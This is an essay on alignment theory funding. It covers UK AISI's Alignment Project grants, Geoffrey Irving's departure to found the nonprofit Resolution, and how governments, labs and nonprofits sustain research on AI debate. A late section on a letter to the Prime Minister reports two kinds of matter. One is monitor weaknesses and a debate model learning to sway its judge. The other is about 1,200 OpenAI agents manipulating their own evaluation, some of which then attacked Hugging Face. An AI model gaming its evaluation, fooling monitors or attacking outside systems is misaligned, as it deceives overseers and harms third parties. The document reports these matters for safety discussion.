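The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, and its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final choice. In February 2026 it announced 60 winners in eight countries, about one applicant in thirteen. By then new partners had added £12 million, bringing the fund to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

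OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, the Canadian and Australian governments' safety institutes and several charities also contributed. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers presented the companies' support as a success for the programme.

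OpenAI joined after the applicants had gone through expert review. It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the selection and would only let the institute fund more of the projects already approved. This protects the first round fairly well against companies choosing the research meant to keep them in check. An institute hoping for more funding could still consider what the donor would like, although there is no sign that this happened.

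OpenAI also explained why it was funding outside researchers. It said its own researchers have the advantage when a project needs the newest models and a great deal of computing power, but not in many other kinds of research. It added that today's main methods might stop working as AI advances, so it makes sense for people elsewhere to work on theory and on ideas that don't fit any company's plans. The fund's subjects include computational complexity theory. OpenAI had paid for the first work on debate and amplification eight years earlier.

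UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the projects as a sample of the range. The closest to debate comes from LawZero, the nonprofit Yoshua Bengio founded. Its "Scientist AI" has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The designers train the checker to have as little will of its own as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives anyone. Debate, by contrast, relies on both AI systems trying to win.

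The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT received funding to study the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what changes when a designer can decide what an agent remembers. A company can make an AI forget the previous week, which an employer can't do with a worker. The institute's safety case sketch includes a similar measure, resetting the data centre after every run.

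The third project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is about the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training. With today's optimisers, researchers can't easily predict which of the many possible solutions a network will settle on. Silverstein helped develop an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The team will test it on a larger scale and see whether it can steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions. If it works, it would help with a problem that the debate theorems don't address, which is how to train a model to learn the good play they prove exists.

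In February both the institute and the government promised that a second round would open in the summer. By August, according to the project's website (UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*), applications were closed and the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The institute gave no reason there, but some of the people who had run the fund had left in the meantime.

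### Irving announces that he is leaving

Irving announced his departure in May 2026 in *Reflections on AISI*. He was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start an alignment research nonprofit there. He called the institute his favourite job so far and said he had mixed feelings about leaving. He would continue to advise it, and he invited experienced research directors to apply for his job.

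Nothing in the announcement suggests a quarrel. Irving wrote that the friction of working in government had in many ways lessened over his two years, and that his stated reasons for joining still held. He thought the institute's results on Mythos, Anthropic's model with unusual hacking skills, had reached officials in Britain and abroad, and that it was an especially good time for technical people to go into government. People leaving a job tend to be polite, and he was also recruiting for the institute. But he was specific about what he valued, and his account of the move as a family decision fits with his continuing to help.

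He was more critical of his earlier belief that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, because they had the models and the scale. He now called this "a bad take". Some research does go most smoothly in a company, such as work that needs full access to the newest model's internals. But he wrote that people there easily come to see that research as the important part, and that some groupthink keeps their efforts within a fairly narrow range of strategies.

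He also gave two reasons why the institute's research had been good. Some work benefited from being done inside government, as when technical findings shaped a policy. Other work was good because the institute was an independent research organisation full of talented people. Proofs about debate are mostly the second kind of work, and he could hope to build the same conditions for it elsewhere.

### Resolution

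The nonprofit launched in June under the name Sequent and soon became Resolution. Besides Irving, two of its seven founders, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, came from the institute's Alignment Team, and the founders said more of the team would follow. The other four came from Timaeus, a small research group. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how a neural network's abilities form during training.

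Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028, with its main office in Berkeley and some staff in London, Melbourne and elsewhere. Its founders believe existing alignment theory nonprofits have been too small to affect how companies train their largest models.

The founders aim for what they call higher confidence. A company can watch its model behave well in thousands of tests, but it controls the conditions of every test. The founders want reasons to believe that the good behaviour will continue in situations nobody controls, such as a project that an AI runs for months in the outside world. They think companies' methods mostly react to problems as they appear, and so give little idea of when those methods will fail.

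Such reasons could come from a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn, or from asymptotic guarantees like those in the institute's agenda. The founders don't expect to prove such a guarantee for real neural networks, so they would prove it under simplifying assumptions and then try to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as they can.

They don't think that any single approach is very likely to succeed, so they plan to fund several:

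| Area | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Debate, amplification and related ways to judge work that people can't check directly |
| Learning theory | An account of what networks learn, and when in training they learn it |
| Heuristic arguments | Estimates of a model's behaviour from its inner workings, as at ARC |
| Game theory | Rules under which AI systems do best by behaving well |
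| Personas | The few underlying patterns that may explain much of how a model behaves |

The founders argue that these lines of research belong in one organisation because each can supply what another lacks. A debate protocol may have an equilibrium in which both sides are honest, but that is useless if training never reaches it. DeepMind's experiments gave some reason to worry about this, since Bob stopped improving before he reached the limit of his ability. Learning theory might show which equilibria training can reach, and the debate theorists could then design their rules around those. The geometry that Timaeus studies might show when in training a small push has the most effect, but not which way to push. Debate could supply that direction, because it produces a judgement about which answer is better.

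The founders think such exchanges need to be frequent, because separate organisations that share results every six months would manage only a handful of rounds before superintelligence if it arrives within a few years.

They also considered joining an AI company, which would have given them access to the newest models. They decided against it partly because they might find that alignment is very hard, and they wanted to be free to say so loudly. They also feared that urgent work on the next model would gradually take over their time. To prevent the same thing in their own organisation, they plan to give a few research directors wide freedom over what their teams study and whom they hire, with Irving in charge overall.

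Resolution is recruiting from the same small group of experienced alignment researchers that other new organisations need. The institute Irving had left was also looking for experienced people. Resolution doesn't initially plan to hire people who still need much supervision, and its founders admit that this could leave fewer openings for newcomers.

### A bet on automated research

Forty to eighty people could not explore all of these areas quickly by hand. Resolution's plan depends on AI systems doing a large share of the research, and its founders say that theory suits this because it offers more ways to catch mistakes. If an AI agent proposes a new rule for debate, with a proof that the rule makes honesty the best strategy, another model or a proof checker such as Lean can look for a gap in the proof. A small training run can then test whether real debaters behave as the theorem predicts.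 Purely experimental work has only the second of these checks.

The founders were encouraged by how fast AI had improved at programming since late 2025 and by its first notable results in research mathematics. AI advanced much further in the months after the launch, and that November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, so this part of the bet looks better now than when they made it.

Someone also has to decide which theorems would matter, and the founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. In Irving's own work, for example, the first version of prover-estimator debate had a faulty definition of stability. An AI could quickly produce many correct proofs based on a definition like that. A failed debate experiment might not expose the fault either, because training can fail for many other reasons.

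Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, had warned in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* about errors that reviewers miss and results that share a hidden assumption. Proofs help more with missed errors than with shared assumptions. Proving a thousand theorems that all treat human judgement as an oracle would not show how well an oracle represents a tired reviewer.

Resolution's founders cite that paper in their plans and say they aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems have no hidden aims. Irving helped write one of the more careful warnings about automated alignment research and then founded an organisation that depends on such research. These choices are consistent if he is right that other researchers will automate anyway, with fewer checks. The founders plan to study how automation can fail while they use it, and to start modestly, with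 people and coding agents building up results together and models from different companies checking one another's work.

### The $160 million grant

Resolution initially hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million. It got $160 million from a single source, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.

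The certain part alone is about three times the first round of the Alignment Project, which was worth about $36 million across sixty teams at early 2026 exchange rates. It is also nine times what the same funder spent on all technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer. Philanthropic money for this kind of work had grown greatly in two years, and the founders expected more from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who would become rich when Anthropic went public.

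Coefficient Giving also moved quickly, confirming the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to its first awards. The comparison is a little unfair to the institute, which had to assess more than 800 proposals from strangers, while Coefficient Giving was backing one group whose leader was widely cited in the field.

Resolution will spend the money on people, access to AI models that do research, and computing for small and medium-sized experiments. It doesn't plan any large training runs. Its salaries are well above what universities and charities usually pay, though it can't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. Resolution will pass on a small part of the grant to researchers elsewhere. For now Coefficient Giving is its only funder, and the founders want to find others once they can show that partly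 automated research produces results.

### What remained in London

The founding team did not include Benjamin Hilton, who had headed the Alignment Team, or its complexity theorist Simon Marshall, or Marie Buhl, who had led the writing of the debate safety case. When Irving, Pfau and Holness-Tofts left, the institute lost the person who had invented debate and the one who had written much of the plan for testing it, but it still had others who knew the theory.

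The institute still has sixty projects to look after. It had promised grant holders that they could discuss their work with an expert from the Alignment Team, and Resolution has now hired some of those experts. The institute is still recruiting on the project's website, where it advertises priority access to the leading models and a structure that lets it operate like a start-up. In his farewell, Irving advertised for people, not specifically theorists, who could direct research on catastrophic risks or large-scale effects on society and explain it to senior decision-makers.

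In July 2026 the UK government moved AI policy, and the institute with it, from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. This brought the institute closer to the center of government in the same year that the American administration was drawing CAISI's leaders towards the White House. The institute still lists open problems in complexity theory, including a request for better versions of prover-estimator debate. One of the people best placed to develop them now works in Berkeley.

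## Whether a government institute protects theory better than a lab or a nonprofit

Suppose a complexity theorist wants to design a debate protocol for a judge who is sometimes wrong, because the protocol Li and colleagues published in October 2026 treats every answer from the judge as correct. The work may take her two years and may end with a proof that no such protocol exists.

Her employer can protect this work in four ways. It can give her time by paying her for two years while she has nothing to show. It can give her continuity by keeping her funding and closest colleagues in place through the second year. It can leave her free to publish the result and say in public what it means, even if that embarrasses the people who pay her. And it can give her access to AI models strong enough to test whether real debaters behave as her theorem predicts, and the computing power to train those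 models.

Companies, government bodies and nonprofits have all employed debate theorists, which allows a comparison on each of these four tests. The comparison is rough because a handful of organisations hired many of the same people in turn.

### Two years with nothing to show

A government institute has no product to sell, so its theorists can work on proofs without the pressure of a release date. The UK institute's Alignment Team made good use of this in 2025, when it published a safety case with some parts left unfilled. A company would have had more reason to hesitate before publishing an AI safety argument it admitted was weak.

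Other work competes for a government theorist's time, and there was more of it by the end of 2026. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations. These jobs need people who understand AI and can explain it to officials. Irving was one of them, and by the end of his time at the institute only about a fifth of his technical advice concerned alignment.

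Google DeepMind has been the most patient of the companies. It funded the 2023 theorem on doubly-efficient debate, and Jonah Brown-Cohen, who works there, has been an author of every major debate protocol since. In 2026 it also paid for the experiments that trained a Gemini model through debate. No publicly known product uses this work. A company can apparently support theory for three years without an obvious return, but only three DeepMind employees produced the theorems (Brown-Cohen, Georgios Piliouras and, until he left in December 2023, Irving). It's hard to tell whether DeepMind has a policy of supporting debate theory or whether the work has continued because of one persistent researcher.

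ARC, Christiano's nonprofit, can pursue goals with about a 10% chance of success, which a minister defending public spending or a manager choosing between research teams would find hard to justify. Resolution's funder does not press it for quick results. Part of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs, and none of it on proving theorems. But Resolution wants theory to change how companies train their largest models within two or three years, because its founders think superintelligence could arrive about then.

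### Ministers, salaries and funders

The British institute has outlasted two prime ministers and a change of governing party. Its budget grew under all of them, and the latest Budget put another £500 million into AI-powered cyber defences, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of that the institute would get, and none of the listed uses is theoretical research.

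Ministers protected the institute more reliably than any particular research inside it. They renamed it and narrowed its scope in 2025, and the Alignment Project's promised second round of grants did not open in 2026. The American institute had even less protection, and Collin Burns lost the job of running it within days.

The British government has also funded theory through ARIA, its agency for high-risk research. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is more than twice the size of the Alignment Project's first round. It pays for mathematical tools meant to prove that an AI system will stay within set limits in a particular job, such as balancing a power grid. The 2022 Act of Parliament that created ARIA bars ministers from dissolving it for ten years and lets it favour projects with a high risk of failure, protections that the AI Security Institute lacks.

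The law that keeps ministers at a distance from ARIA does not do the same for companies. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, who had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to keep his ARIA post. In her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She did not allege that ARIA had favoured the company in any grant.

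Pay is the usual worry about keeping staff in government. In 2025 the institute advertised research posts at between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, plus an employer's pension contribution of about 29%. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with attracting top technical people despite paying less than the private sector. The gap probably matters less for complexity theorists than for machine-learning engineers, since many theorists would otherwise be on a university salary. A well-funded nonprofit may be a more serious rival for theorists. Resolution does the same kind of theory and pays well above university rates, and two of its founders besides Irving came from the institute's Alignment Team.

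Resolution's weakness is that all its money comes from Coefficient Giving. If that funder withdrew, Resolution would have no minister to appeal to and no other backer. Its founders also hope to raise at least ten times their initial target of $100 million to $150 million if they can show that many lines of automated research work in parallel. They expect some of their future money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic going public, so Resolution may end up depending on the AI companies' financial success even though it works outside them.

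### Seventeen days

The UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its testing depends on companies' goodwill. It lost some of that goodwill in September 2026.

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions. According to the Press Association story that AJ Bell ran as *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week.

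Later that month, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, which it described as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

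The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the gap in access at seventeen days and conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged position for granted.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory power over model access as one of ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The MPs warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. But a new law might not have helped in September, because a British statute could set conditions for selling a model in Britain but couldn't overrule the White House. The committee also notes that most of the advanced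 models are developed by firms in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

None of this did much harm to the theory of debate. A theorist doesn't need an advanced model to prove that a judge needs to read only 23 bits of a debate. Experiments on debate do need strong models, and early access to a finished one isn't enough, because the researchers have to train the debaters through many rounds. DeepMind could do that with a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class because it owned the model. The Harvard students who tried prover-estimator debate had to use small models, and Arcadia Alignment trained none at all. Companies therefore have an advantage in these experiments over both the institute and the nonprofits.

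If AI systems are to find the proofs, early access becomes more valuable, because the organisation with the best model finds them first. Resolution's founders wrote in June that companies might refuse to share their strongest models with outside groups that lacked expensive security, or might not be free to share them if someone else had a say, as happened with the White House's request three months later. The founders gave this as one reason to build a single large organisation, which can spread the cost of security over many projects. They also want to share their research software with smaller groups, but admit that they don't know how to reconcile this with the security that companies may demand.

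An office in Berkeley might help Resolution qualify under a rule that favours American organisations. But Resolution also has staff in London and Melbourne, and Stan cites a Bloomberg report that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A similar rule could leave some of Resolution's staff without access to models that their colleagues can use.

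### A letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter about the risks of advanced AI (De Zoete and Burnikell 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were writing as civil servants to the head of the government that employs them, so the letter is a useful test of how freely the institute can speak.

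They wrote plainly that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Alignment Team had written something close to this in its research agenda eighteen months earlier, but this time a prime minister read it to a parliamentary committee.

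ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, summarises the evidence in the letter, and several of the points concern oversight. An automated monitor at Anthropic raises alarms on about 100,000 logs of AI agents' work, of which people read about fifty. When GPT-6.2 Astra had to check another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations. When it could also read that model's written reasoning, it missed 51%. Debate theorists would recognise the second result, since a judge who does worse after reading more is their central problem. Perhaps the reasoning made the violations look acceptable, much as the solver in DeepMind's experiment learned to insert comments that swayed the judge.

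The letter also described how about 1,200 OpenAI agents had worked together in July to manipulate their own evaluation, and how some 700 of them went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. The institute needs OpenAI's goodwill to test its models, so including this account took some independence, though not much, because the press had covered the attack widely by September.

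Much of the letter's other evidence came from the companies themselves or from METR, a nonprofit that had worked from internal company data. But *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) highlights the institute's own measurements of the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete alone. That length had been doubling every eight months. By February it was doubling in under five, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still.

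Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter on the day he appeared before the committee, and the letter supported his plan for an international agreement on AI under Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. So the episode is little evidence of what would happen if the directors reached a conclusion that a minister disliked. A letter arguing that the government's reliance on voluntary testing had failed would be a harder test.

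MPs have been less satisfied with the institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that a July request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. The cause may have been only poor scheduling. Still, the institute found time to brief the prime minister, and its value as an independent voice depends on speaking to his critics as well.

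People inside companies can speak more freely than one might expect. In September Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Jacob Coxon criticized Anthropic and OpenAI more harshly, but he did so while resigning from Anthropic. Companies have also published unwelcome theory. The obfuscated arguments problem, still the most damaging result about debate, came out of OpenAI's own project in 2020. DeepMind's researchers wrote that debate training probably teaches models to fool the judge by default.

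But these papers undermined a research idea, and no company was selling a product that depended on it. The theorist in the opening example might prove something more damaging, such as that the method a company uses to supervise its newest model can't work. Resolution's founders chose to stay independent with that sort of result in mind, and gave "We might need to yell" as one of their reasons. Their default is to publish openly and quickly, after checking that a result couldn't help someone do harm.

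The theorists haven't yet had to object loudly, so nobody knows how their funder would react. Nonprofits can also have close ties to AI companies. Christiano runs ARC and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he publicly warned about the industry when he joined.

### Irving's second thoughts

Irving no longer thinks most of the safety research he cares about belongs inside companies. In *Reflections on AISI*, he argued that it was far from clear that companies' narrow range of strategies would succeed, and that outside groups might supply strategies that work.

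Resolution's founders, including Irving, believe that most safety research in companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

DeepMind is the best counterexample to this. After Irving left, it kept funding the theory he cared about most, and its researchers then ran the most informative experiment on debate training so far, which nobody outside a company could have run. Companies may also have settled on a few strategies because they tried others and saw them fail. Irving was about to launch a nonprofit when he wrote his reassessment, so he had some stake in its conclusion. Resolution's founders concede that joining a company would have solved their problems with model access and security and shown them how companies train their models.

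Irving's argument still holds against most of these objections. The companies may be right about which strategies look best, but if those strategies share a weakness that appears only in more capable systems, somebody should be working on the others. A few dozen theorists cost very little compared with training a large model. DeepMind's support for debate is an exception to the pattern he describes, but a weak one if it has depended on two people since he left.

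His reassessment is harder on government than it first appears. He still thinks governments have a critical part to play, and that the range of safe things they could do, after shrinking for a while, has recently grown enormously. But while this is a case for having technical people near ministers, mathematicians proving theorems about debate need only a good independent research organisation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute, go further. They argue that it should concentrate on work that only it can do and not become a research funder, to avoid overstretching its technical staff. They would rather see it set research agendas on subjects such as verifying AI systems, in partnership with ARIA.

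The argument for the institute is that its position shaped the theory. Its advisers had to ask what a company would need to show before anyone should trust a superhuman system. That question led to the safety case sketch, then to the list of gaps, and then to sixty grants for people who might fill them. Researchers who chose problems for their elegance might never have drawn up such a list. The institute also chose the projects through its own process, even though OpenAI paid for some of them, which makes the results easier to trust. But running the fund took up scarce experts' time, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri would predict, and the institute lost some of those experts before the grants were a year old.

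### After the leading theorist leaves

Irving said he was moving to California for family reasons, and nothing contradicts him, so his departure is poor evidence that the government drove theory out. Four organisations have now lost their best-known theorist, and what each did afterwards is better evidence.

| Host | Who left | What became of the theory |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Irving in 2019, Christiano in January 2021 | Barnes and Christiano carried on through 2020, but the next theorem came from DeepMind, where Irving had gone |
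| Google DeepMind | Irving, December 2023 | Brown-Cohen and Piliouras carried on, partly in collaboration with Irving |
| ARC | Christiano, April 2024 | The work on heuristic arguments continued, and he came back in 2026 to lead it |
| UK AISI | Irving, Pfau and Holness-Tofts, mid-2026 | The grants and the list of open problems remain, but nobody from the institute was an author of October's new protocol |

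The institute's visible work since June has been mostly on testing. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, reports that the institute published technical guidance in October on the gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate advanced models. The former AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Both pieces of work are useful, but neither is about scalable oversight.

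Six months is too short to judge by, since a theorem can take more than a year to reach print and the institute may have some in progress. The institute also lost three people at once, while DeepMind lost one and kept his co-authors. But there is reason to expect theory to be more fragile in a government institute than at ARC. ARC was founded to do theory, so the staff who remained after its founder left had little else to work on. The institute has more than a hundred technical staff and new models to test every few weeks, and the prime minister wants standards before a summit. If nobody senior insists on debate theory, other work will take its place even if nobody decides to stop it.
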